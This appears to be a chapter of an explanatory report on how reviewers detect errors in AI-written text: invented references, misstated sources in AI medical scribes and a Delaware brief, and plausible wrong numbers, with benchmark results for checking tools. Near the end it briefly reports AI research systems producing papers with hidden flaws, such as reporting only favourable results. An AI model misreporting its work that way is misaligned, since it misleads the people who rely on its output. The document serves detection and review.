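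Near-miss titles, which differ only slightly from real ones, need a word-by-word comparison. Many programs allow small differences from the title in a database so that typing errors don't cause false alarms, but they can then also accept a title with "Want" in place of "Need". A strict program will flag harmless slips. *HALLMARK* counts some titles as near misses because they lack a hyphen or use a British spelling instead of an American one, and a careful typist could easily make either slip.

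Whether such an entry counts as "fabricated" depends on the definition. "Attention Is All You Want" could equally be a misquoted reference to a real paper. *HALLMARK* found that the ranking of checkers changes if flagging a real work cited with wrong details counts as a false accusation. Conferences have not agreed on a definition.

If a reference has no identifier, or its identifier leads to a different work, the reviewer has to search by title. Finding nothing in one database is weak evidence of fabrication. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so a genuine paper is often missing from one of them. *HALLMARK* reports that flagging every reference missing from at least one source wrongly flagged 73% of the genuine ones. Flagging only those missing from all the sources reduced this to 5%.

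Some real works will fail even that test. Foreign-language journals, old book chapters and a hospital's internal reports may not be in any of the usual databases. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes Lee telling the *Guardian* that many lower-court decisions never reach a public collection. Searches can also fail for technical reasons. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article followed the Google Scholar links for the ten references in the *Lancet* letter itself, and two of the links returned no match, though the works are presumably real.

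The contents list of the cited journal issue is better evidence than a failed search because it shows whether the article appeared in that issue. If a work has no such list, the person who cited it should be able to produce a copy.

A search can also make a fake reference look real. Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in other papers' references, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that matched no real publication. Their method accepted any title that several papers had cited, so it would have accepted a fake cited that often. Ansari traced one fake reference in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. The model may have learned the reference from that preprint. A reviewer should therefore open the work itself, or at least the publisher's page for it, instead of relying on a search result. Opening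 the work is also the only way to see whether it supports the claim.

### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Programs can run these checks on a whole reference list in about a minute, but their error rates vary widely. These are some of *HALLMARK*'s results for 1,119 references, about half of them faulty.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up only | 22% | 4% |
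| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no look-up | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no look-up | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, no look-up | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database look-ups | 97% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no look-up | 91% | 70% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with look-ups | 99% | 4% |

The models without look-ups were checking by reading, since they had only the reference and their memory. Claude Opus 4.7 did remarkably well, which shows that a reader who knows the literature well enough can detect most of these fakes. But nearly all the genuine references were to papers from 2021 to 2023 at five major AI conferences, which the models had likely seen in training. On genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, eight of the 12 models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89%, apparently because they mistook unfamiliar papers for fakes. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 7%, no more than for older papers in the same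 round of tests, but it may have learned about the newer papers in training too. For most models, the hardest faults to detect were near-miss titles and wrong authors on real papers, and a person working from memory would probably struggle with the same ones.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases improved its detection rate but not its false alarm rate, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. The combination in the last row avoids this by first checking every reference with a fixed-rule program and passing only the unresolved ones to the model. That program was developed alongside the test, and *HALLMARK* warns that the program's results are an upper bound.

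Shi and colleagues tested other checkers on 467 faulty and 2,889 genuine references collected from real papers. They too counted a reference as fake if it cited a real work but got its details wrong.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% |

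CiteAudit, the researchers' own system, checks ten references in about 11 seconds. It searches the web first, then scholarly databases if the web search is inconclusive. The general-purpose models did not always search when told to, which may partly explain their results.

A checker's false alarm rate on one test may not carry over to another. In a second test, where Shi and colleagues made the fakes by altering real references, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 genuine references. On the references from real papers, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47% between the same two tests, while its detection rate stayed at 72%. An organisation would do well to test a checker on a few hundred references it already knows are genuine before relying on it.

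False alarms are a bigger problem for a conference than for a reviewer checking a single draft. *HALLMARK* considers a conference where 2% of references are faulty. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the independent checker whose flags were most reliable, only about one flag in six would be right, and every flag casts suspicion on a named author. If a single draft has 50 references and one is fake, a checker with CiteAudit's error rates would flag three or four, almost always including the fake, and the reviewer could look those up by hand in a few minutes. With GPTZero's rates, the reviewer would have about 24 to look up and would still miss the fake more than a quarter of the time.

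## Misstatements of real sources

A reference can pass every check in the previous section and still mislead, because the cited work is real but doesn't support the claim. The 6-PACK trial in the sample briefing is an example. The misstated source can also be a conversation, a meeting or a patient's record. To detect a misstatement, a reviewer needs the source or a good memory of it.

### Common forms

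The table shows five common forms of misstatement. The sentences are invented, but those about the ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), the grandmother and the knees are based on errors in AI-written medical notes described later in this section.

| Form | What the source says | What the draft says |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge removed | Alert signs may have contributed to the drop in falls. | Alert signs reduced falls. |
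| Plan reported as done | Reception will book an ECG for the patient. | The patient had an ECG in clinic today. |
| Finding widened | Education halved falls among patients with intact cognition. | Education halved falls among older inpatients. |
| Claim given to the wrong person | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer. | The patient's mother had cancer. |
| Negation flipped | The patient reports swollen knees. | The patient reports no swelling in the knees. |

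Each false sentence is grammatical and reuses most of the source's words. Removing a hedge leaves no gap, and the shorter sentence may even look like good editing. Many patients have an ECG during a clinic visit, so a reader has no reason to doubt that this one did. A reader will notice that "with intact cognition" is missing only if they already know the trial included other patients. Mothers and grandmothers both appear in family histories, and "no swelling" is a routine phrase in medical notes. The likelihood ratio described earlier is therefore close to 1, and it may fall below 1 if readers take a firm statement as a sign that the writer knew the facts.

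A hurried look at the source can miss these errors too. A reviewer who searches a transcript for "ECG" will find the word, but may approve the sentence without noticing that the speaker meant a future appointment. The words that matter are often small ones, such as "may", "will" and "not".

AI summaries of research often make broader claims than the original papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for changes such as a shift from the past tense to the present, which turns a result in one group of patients into a general claim about a treatment. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals. Three of them, including GPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries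 were also nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

A model can also supply a false reason for a true event. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record in which a decision to increase diabetes medication was "due to worsening control". According to the full record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated 500 mg of the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. A rater who had checked the full record caught the error. A doctor reading only the summary would probably accept the stated reason, because worsening control is a common reason for raising a dose.

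### A correction that kept the false law

In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated citations, quotations and statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged using a generative AI tool to revise the text without checking the citations, and filed a corrected brief.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge, Will (2026), found that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest) almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with those of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and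 contains no such principle. In a further letter, the lawyer insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. Confirming in a legal database that *Perconti* exists would not have revealed the misstatement.

Deleting the quotation marks also made the errors harder to expose. A reader can search a judgment for quoted words and find within seconds that they are missing, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the judgment and deciding whether it supports the claim.

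*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used the tool to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not verify the authorities himself before filing. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. In November, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not hold the firm jointly responsible. His clients had won the fee dispute in February, so the false statements of law did not lose them the case.

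The same judge had earlier noted, in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, that some of the authorities cited in a motion did not support the propositions attributed to them (Will, 2025).

### How often AI scribes misstate a consultation

An AI scribe turns a conversation between a clinician and a patient into a draft medical note, which the clinician then signs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) counts the errors that three commercial scribes made on the same 142 consultations. The researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They used none of Composo's commercial products to make the measurements, and they released their prompts and findings but did not name the scribes.

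Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British general practitioners with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of these they included details that scribes tend to mishandle. None of the consultations involved real patients. Two of the scribes listened to replayed audio, while the third received transcripts and wrote two notes for each consultation in different formats. Together, the scribes produced 565 notes.

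Claude Opus 5 first went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately checked each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

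This panel upheld 618 findings. At least one appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several findings often described the same mistake, and by one estimate the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. Using a written clinical scale, a model graded 476 of the 618 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect a patient's care or safety.

The rate was 43% for the British recordings, 28% for the American visits and 17% for the consultations that the researchers had written, so the traps they planted did not inflate the overall rate. The three scribes had errors in 21%, 40% and 42% of their notes. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the scribes, partly because the scribes received the consultations in different ways.

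Of the findings, 33.5% were wrong statements, 29.3% were additions, 23.1% were omissions and 7.4% were irrelevant or misplaced text. The rest fitted none of these types. A program also grouped the findings by their descriptions into 17 narrower classes, 12 of which are listed in the table. The other five mainly concern missing information, such as allergies and diagnoses, and wrong test results or measurements.

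| Class | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient who gives his name as John Smith becomes a 32-year-old woman. |
| Relative time turned into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date. |
| Conversation written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call reports examination findings. |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG still to be arranged appears as performed that day. |
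| Invented or reversed details of symptoms | 28 | 12 | The note says symptoms affect sleep, which nobody mentioned. |
| Invented year | 21 | 2 | "Last December" becomes December 2025, which conflicts with the patient's stated age. |
| Advice or answers that never occurred | 20 | 8 | A question about a previous doctor's advice becomes advice given in this consultation. |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | A grandmother's cancer becomes the mother's. |
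| False denial of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | The patient reports inflamed knees, and the note records no swelling. |
| Options recorded as orders | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions. |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The note records a thumb splint that the clinician had immediately replaced with a wrist brace. |
| Urgent warning made routine | 10 | 4 | Sudden weight gain, a reason for urgent contact, becomes a matter for a routine appointment. |

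The number of consultations shows how widely each class occurred. All 18 findings about relatives come from one conversation, so they are weak evidence of how often scribes confuse family members.

In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The scribe's note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Two of the three products made this kind of error. A later doctor could easily assume that a colleague had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it.

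Unlike that later doctor, the signing clinician may remember making the call. If so, they know that no examination took place and can detect the error without a transcript. But a clinician who signs a day's notes in one sitting may have forgotten which patient had an ECG and which was to have one later.

Some errors come from gaps in the recording. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so a later doctor who believed the note might withhold it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. An oncologist would find that name odd, but the aspirin allergy looks like any other allergy.

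The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many hospitals would supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding all findings of invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues do not present the lower figure as an estimate for scribes connected to records, because a record might prevent other errors or fail to prevent some of the excluded ones.

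Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors a clinician would catch before signing. They expect clinicians to overlook an invented date because it looks like careful record-keeping, but they call this an inference. They also did not count errors in notes written by clinicians, so the results can't show whether the scribes do worse. How many errors clinicians catch matters for regulation because in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and that decision relies on the clinician's review.

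### How the review instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on the instructions to the reviewing model. They had the same model, Claude Opus 5, rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, using the same evidence and settings. The new instruction was to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

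It upheld 1,023 candidates (79.0%), up from 121 (9.3%). It reversed 902 rejections and kept every finding it had upheld before. GPT-5.5, working alone with the strict instruction, upheld 17.8%, so the choice of model mattered much less than the instruction.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
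| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The "lenient" instruction accepts candidate errors more readily, so it counts the most errors against the scribes. Fox and colleagues do not treat either count as the true one. They cite another study, by a company that sells medical documentation software, in which the flagged rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the source.

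Human judgement did not settle which standard is right. A physician who co-wrote the study accepted 20 of 21 findings that the panel had upheld, and an independent clinician accepted all 12 in a separate sample. Neither knew which candidates the panel had upheld, and they also accepted all 13 mixed-in candidates that the panel had rejected. The panel may have been stricter than practising clinicians would be, or people shown a possible error may tend to agree that it is one.

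Some forms of misstatement take more judgement to identify than others. With the strict instruction, the panel upheld 21% of the candidates about claims attributed to the wrong person or source and 14% of those about flipped negations, but less than 5% of those about plans or possibilities written as done or definite. A transcript usually shows who had cancer, but it may not settle whether a clinician who says "this looks viral" has made a diagnosis. If the note then says "viral infection", reviewers may disagree about whether it removed a hedge or only tidied up speech. Removed hedges are therefore hard to count even with the source at hand.

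This also affects detection rates, which depend on how many errors a text is taken to contain. Suppose a clinician corrects 60 errors in the 115 notes, all among the 134 findings that the full panel upheld. The clinician's detection rate is 45% by the panel's count and 6% by the lenient one. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain its error rate from the supplier, but no agreed standard exists for producing that rate. Two suppliers' figures are comparable only if both used the same instructions on similar consultations.

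### What scientists notice about their own papers

For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, presented at the CHI conference, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each scientist chose three of their own papers, which they would know better than most other documents, and wrote 12 questions about them. A system then retrieved passages from the papers and passed them to a language model, which answered the questions.

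The scientists first read the answers and commented aloud on any faults. They then went through questions based on a list of error types that the researchers had developed with other scientists. The table shows how many of the ten scientists reported each type of error at each stage. The second column appears to count only new reports, since it is zero for errors that everyone had already mentioned.

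| Error in the answer | Unprompted | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Gets details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Contradicts itself | 5 | 0 |
| Confuses which source contains what | 4 | 0 |
| Credits information to the wrong paper | 3 | 2 |
| Invents page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

All ten scientists noticed without help when an answer misinterpreted their work. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as wrong authors, journals or dates, because the scientist's own name was wrong. With the list, eight more reported such errors according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. The scientists knew enough to recognise at least some of these errors but had not been looking for them, like Shafto's proofreaders, who could correct many errors once someone had marked them.

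Some of the errors would have convinced anyone outside the field. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the system described a device that works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist pointed out that it works by diffraction, as its name indicates. Earlier in the study, the system expanded "BVI noise", a term from aircraft acoustics, as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then gave a consistent but wrong explanation based on that mistake.

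An accurate answer can also misrepresent what a paper says on the question asked. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and was told about their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it did not answer the question. Another asked for experimental results and got the design goals. A reader who skimmed that answer could mistake what the engineers had hoped to achieve for what they measured.

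The study can't give detection rates, because nobody established how many errors the answers contained. The scientists always used the list second, so some of the new reports may have come from spending longer on the answers. The model, Mixtral, was small, is now outdated, and made many obvious mistakes. A current model would probably make fewer of the misinterpretations that the scientists caught unprompted, but the study doesn't show how often scientists would notice rarer, subtler ones.

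### Errors that remain after a doctor's edit

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at NYU Langone, a group of hospitals in New York, in which doctors did more than read the drafts. The study used 100 hospital stays from December 2023. Each stay had two summaries, one written by clinicians at the time and one produced from the patient's notes by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

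Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without being told which one AI had written. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Attending physicians (senior doctors) then read the record and compared the two edited summaries, also without being told who had written them.

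In 26% of the 200 comparisons, the attending physicians judged that the clinician-written summary had less invented or erroneous content than the AI-written one. They favoured the AI summary in 9.5% and saw no difference in the rest. When they preferred the clinician's version on this point, they usually called it only slightly better. They also rated the AI summaries as more complete. They attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. Readers can detect the ordering errors only if they know the actual sequence of events.

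The attending physicians compared pairs of edited summaries and did not count errors, but *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that they flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Nobody rated the summaries for errors before the residents edited them, so the AI drafts may have started with more errors, or the residents may have trusted them more and corrected a smaller share. Small and colleagues list automation bias, the way the tool processed the notes, and the study's design as possible causes.

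The tool's design probably contributed to the errors in the order of events. Because the models could process only a limited amount of text, the tool summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries and then summarised the differences between days. Small and colleagues say that this often put events in the wrong order, and that newer models make the workaround unnecessary. The residents may also have missed more errors under the three-minute limit than they would in normal work. Even so, the pilot shows that errors can remain after a doctor has read the record and edited the draft.

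NYU Langone has since changed the tool so that each fact in a summary links to the clinical note it came from. A reviewer no longer has to search the whole record to check a fact, but still has to open the note and read the relevant passage. Programs can do some of this checking. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries. At that rate, the checker and the clinicians would disagree on about three statements in a 40-statement summary.

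## Plausible wrong numbers

Wrong numbers fall into three groups. Some contradict other numbers on the page, as the ward figures in the sample briefing contradict the total of 214 falls. Some are impossible or very unlikely. The rest are consistent with everything the reader can see.

In Fox and colleagues' census of AI scribes, one note recorded a patient's temperature as 13.7°C. That is far too low for a patient who is conscious and talking, so any reader can see that the figure is wrong. Another note gave a patient's HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar levels over the past few months, as 7.0%, while the transcript gives a recalled value of about 7.7%. Both are ordinary values for someone with diabetes, but 7% is a common treatment target, so a later doctor who trusted the note might leave the treatment unchanged. A third note gave a paracetamol dose of 500 mg up to four times a day,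 which is also an ordinary dose but half of what the clinician had said.

A reader can catch a wrong number from the page alone only if the page gives something to compare it with. If a draft says that "88 of 446 patients (19.6%)" fell, a reader can calculate that the share is actually 19.7%. If the draft gives only "19.6%", the reader can't do this check. Reviewers can therefore make more errors detectable by asking for the counts behind every percentage.

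### Sums, percentages and units

Simple arithmetic can reveal errors in published figures. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reproduces another team's results in a table with four rows: 43.0%, 35.0%, 17.8% and 2.0%. The printed total is 100%, but the rows add up to 97.8%. The table doesn't show whether a row is missing or a percentage is wrong.

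Readers can check subtraction in the same way. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports how often two specially trained models invented amounts of money in financial summaries. It gives the rates as 82.5% and 90.8% and the difference as 7.9 points, but the difference is 8.3. The abstract gives the higher rate as 98%. Elsewhere the paper describes that rate as 26.2 points above 64.6%, which again makes 90.8%, so the abstract is probably wrong, though only the study's data could confirm this.

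Recomputing a percentage can also raise a false alarm. In their main results table, Aurigemma and Panko report that software detected 5 of 97 errors, or 0.52%. The percentage is correct because five people each ran two programs, which gave the software 970 chances to flag an error. A reviewer who divided 5 by 97 would get 5.2% and might suspect a misplaced decimal point.

Comparing units and orders of magnitude takes a little knowledge as well as arithmetic. In the sample briefing, 214 falls at a rate of 5.6 per 1,000 occupied bed days imply about 38,000 bed days a year, or about 105 occupied beds. A board member at a 600-bed hospital would know from that figure that something was badly wrong, but the briefing looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't worked out the number of beds.

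Company accounts are unusually easy to check because they state many amounts more than once. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash in the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, planted errors in the accounts of 43 large American companies to test whether language models would notice. Some of the altered lines did not appear in the version shown to the models, and Panda left these out of the scores because nothing on the page could reveal them. Rounding hid others. The best-calibrated model found every error when the accounts gave exact figures, but 79% when they were rounded as in real reports. (Nine of the 14 models flagged nearly every correct set of accounts.)

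Programs can check a paper's arithmetic once the numbers have been found. In Zubeldia and colleagues' system, two language models separately list the paper's numerical statements and record where each one appears. If the models agree, and a further reading of the paper gives the same number, a fixed program does the calculation. The program can run eleven kinds of check, such as adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total.

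### Recomputing p-values

Scientific papers often report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. They usually report the p-value with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size. Anyone can recompute the p-value from these two numbers.

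For example, a paper might report a t statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.03. The usual two-sided test gives 0.068, so the result isn't significant. Few readers could see this without a calculation, because all three reported numbers are common values.

A program called statcheck makes this comparison automatically. It converts an article to plain text, finds results written in the standard style of psychology journals and recomputes each p-value. Michèle Nuijten of Tilburg University, one of its developers, describes a study that used it to check more than 250,000 p-values in articles published by eight major psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. About half of the papers with such tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. In one paper in eight, the mismatch might have changed the conclusion about significance. Nuijten recommends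 running statcheck on manuscripts to catch these errors before publication.

There are several reasons not to read these figures as error rates. The example above would be correct if the researchers had used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction and halves the p-value to 0.034. Adjustments for running several tests can also make a correct p-value look wrong. The figure of one half is a proportion of papers, and a paper with dozens of tests has dozens of chances to contain an error. The program also cannot identify which of the three numbers is wrong. A p-value passes the check if it matches its test statistic, even if both come from the wrong analysis.

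### Means that cannot occur

Suppose 20 nurses rate a new alert sign from 1 to 5, and a draft gives their mean rating as 3.47. The ratings are whole numbers, so their sum is too, and dividing that sum by 20 always gives a multiple of 0.05. A sum of 69 gives 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings has a mean of 3.47.

Nick Brown and James Heathers call this check GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test catches a random ending 80% of the time. In general, with n answers and n below 100, it catches

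1 − n/100

of random endings. That is half with 50 answers and a tenth with 90. With 100 or more, every ending is possible and the test catches nothing.

Many wrong means do not end in random digits. If a model copies the mean for a different question answered by the same 20 nurses, the figure will always pass GRIM because it is a real mean of 20 whole numbers. GRIM is better at catching typing errors and invented figures.

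In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals but could apply it to only 71. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

A mean that looks impossible can have an innocent explanation. If one of the 20 nurses skipped the question, the total is divided by 19, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. If each nurse's score is the average of three questions, the total is divided by 60, and 208/60 also rounds to 3.47. Papers often report the number of participants but not how many answered each question. A failed GRIM test therefore doesn't prove an error, much less misconduct, but it is a reason to ask for the data.

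### How often people find wrong numbers unaided

All these checks are calculations, so a reader has to stop reading, choose which numbers to combine and work out the answer.

A reader who skips the calculation can only ask whether a number looks reasonable. Raymond Panko, who has collected decades of experiments on people looking for errors in spreadsheets, calls this a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little or nothing (*Spreadsheet Errors*, 2000). One danger, he says, is that the check reassures people whatever happens. Those who find a few errors conclude that they are good at finding them, and those who find none conclude that the spreadsheet is correct.

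Careful inspection finds more errors but still misses many. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. The rate depends heavily on the error. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' experience looked for 15 errors planted in a spreadsheet. Anderson also tested 11 checking programs on it. Aurigemma and Panko reproduce the results, some of which are below.

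| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula contains 25 instead of a reference to cell C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Mistyped number in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

The mistyped number is the most similar of these errors to a plausible wrong number in a draft. About two-thirds of the participants missed it, and so did every program, because a program that checks the structure of formulas can't tell whether a typed number is correct.

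Planted errors may differ from the ones people make naturally, so Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors. Other students (44 of them in one passage of the paper, 33 in another) each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 56% of the errors overall, with a rate of 69% when the spreadsheet's author had planned the right entry but typed it wrongly and 48% when the plan itself was wrong. An entry based on a wrong plan may show no sign of the mistake, because the author carried out the plan correctly.

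Panko cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than others, though they finished sooner. Working in groups helped more than experience did. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) describes a 1999 experiment by Panko in which individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. Three people who missed errors independently would together have found about 95%, so the group members probably tended to miss the same ones. Students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only 20 or so different formulas.

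These inspectors could see the formulas, whereas someone who reads "the rate fell by 6.8%" in a draft sees only the result. The 60% average is therefore probably too high for reports, except where an error contradicts something else on the page.

### Wrong numbers in AI-written text

Recent measurements suggest that most numbers in AI-written research reports are right and that the wrong ones are hard to notice. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), AI agents, which are programs that run code and edit files by themselves, revised papers using the raw results of ten research projects. The agents added or changed 1,192 numbers in 40 drafts. Two language models separately checked a random sample of 300 against the raw data, and both judged about 4% to be wrong. People also recomputed 122 of the 300 by hand. These are some of the errors they confirmed.

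| Printed | The data give | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0% | −3.05% | Rounded towards zero |
| 48 points | 24 points | 48 episodes out of 200, printed as percentage points |
| 19.6% | 19.7% | Wrong denominator |
| +6.8 | 5.9 | Calculated from a different set of runs |
| 14 series | 12 series | Counted two variants as separate series |

The rounding slip hardly matters, while the unit error doubles an effect. Neither number looks odd.

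Even if only 4% of numbers are wrong, most documents can contain an error. The drafts gained about 30 numbers each, so if the errors were independent, about 70% of drafts would have at least one. That is fairly close to an earlier result cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), in which Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven papers by an AI system.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a much lower rate. People checked 618 numbers in five finished AI-written papers and found one wrong, a p-value that the results did not reproduce. They more often found claims that went beyond the evidence. Nguyen and Bagci sampled only numbers that agents had added or changed during revision, many of them new calculations. The papers also came from different systems, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

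Most wrong numbers in AI-written papers seem to be real measurements of something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced a sample of numerical claims by research agents back to the agents' own files and found 53 that the files did not support. In 47 of these, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper presented an older method's accuracy as the new method's. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, which matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Such numbers are likely to have a believable size and number of decimals because they were actually measured.

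Models can also invent numbers. Li and Liu gave Mistral-7B financial texts that contained no absolute amounts and asked for summaries. The original model invented an amount of money in 0.8% of them. After further training on financial writing, it did so in 90% to 100%. Stock phrases such as "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in up to half of the outputs about unrelated companies. A reader would have no reason to doubt that figure in a single summary, but might notice the repetition when comparing ten. The model is small and old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that training a model to sound more professional can make it invent more numbers.

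Models may also make more errors when they have to calculate a number than when they can look it up. *FAITH* (2025) hides numbers in companies' annual reports and asks models to recover them. According to Panda, the best models were right 95.6% of the time when they could look up the answer, and almost never when they had to calculate it from several variables. The agents in Nguyen and Bagci's study could run code, which probably helps explain why most of their calculations were correct.

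In medical text, Fox and colleagues' census lists 21 findings of distorted diabetes results and 13 of vital signs that were corrupted or never measured. Each group comes from only four of the 142 consultations, too few to estimate a reliable rate.

AI checkers also have trouble with small differences. *FinGround* (2026), a system that compares financial claims with source documents, detected 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the correct one. Most of the errors it missed were off by no more than 0.3 percentage points or, for amounts of money, by about 2%. The test had 50 claims, and 71.4% of 50 is not a whole number, so the figure would fail a GRIM test, though it may be an average over several runs.

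### What only the data can settle

To detect a wrong number that is consistent with the rest of the paper, a reviewer needs the data behind it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested this with four kinds of hidden flaw in papers by AI research systems, including reporting only the most favourable results. An automated auditor that saw only the paper did little better than chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports the auditor's accuracy as 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the records of the work.

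A number isn't necessarily supported just because the same value appears somewhere in the data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program that only looked for a matching value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A stricter version also compared the words around the number with the labels in the data. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers this version approved. They also found a proper source for more than half of the numbers it did not approve, so a number that a program can't trace may well be correct.

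Recalculating a number is more reliable than looking up its stored value. Nguyen and Bagci asked the agents to write a few lines of code to compute each number from the raw data, and a program compared the result with the printed figure. Recalculation caught 12 of the 13 errors that both models had identified, while looking up stored values caught one. The two methods wrongly flagged about the same share of correct numbers, 12% and 11%.

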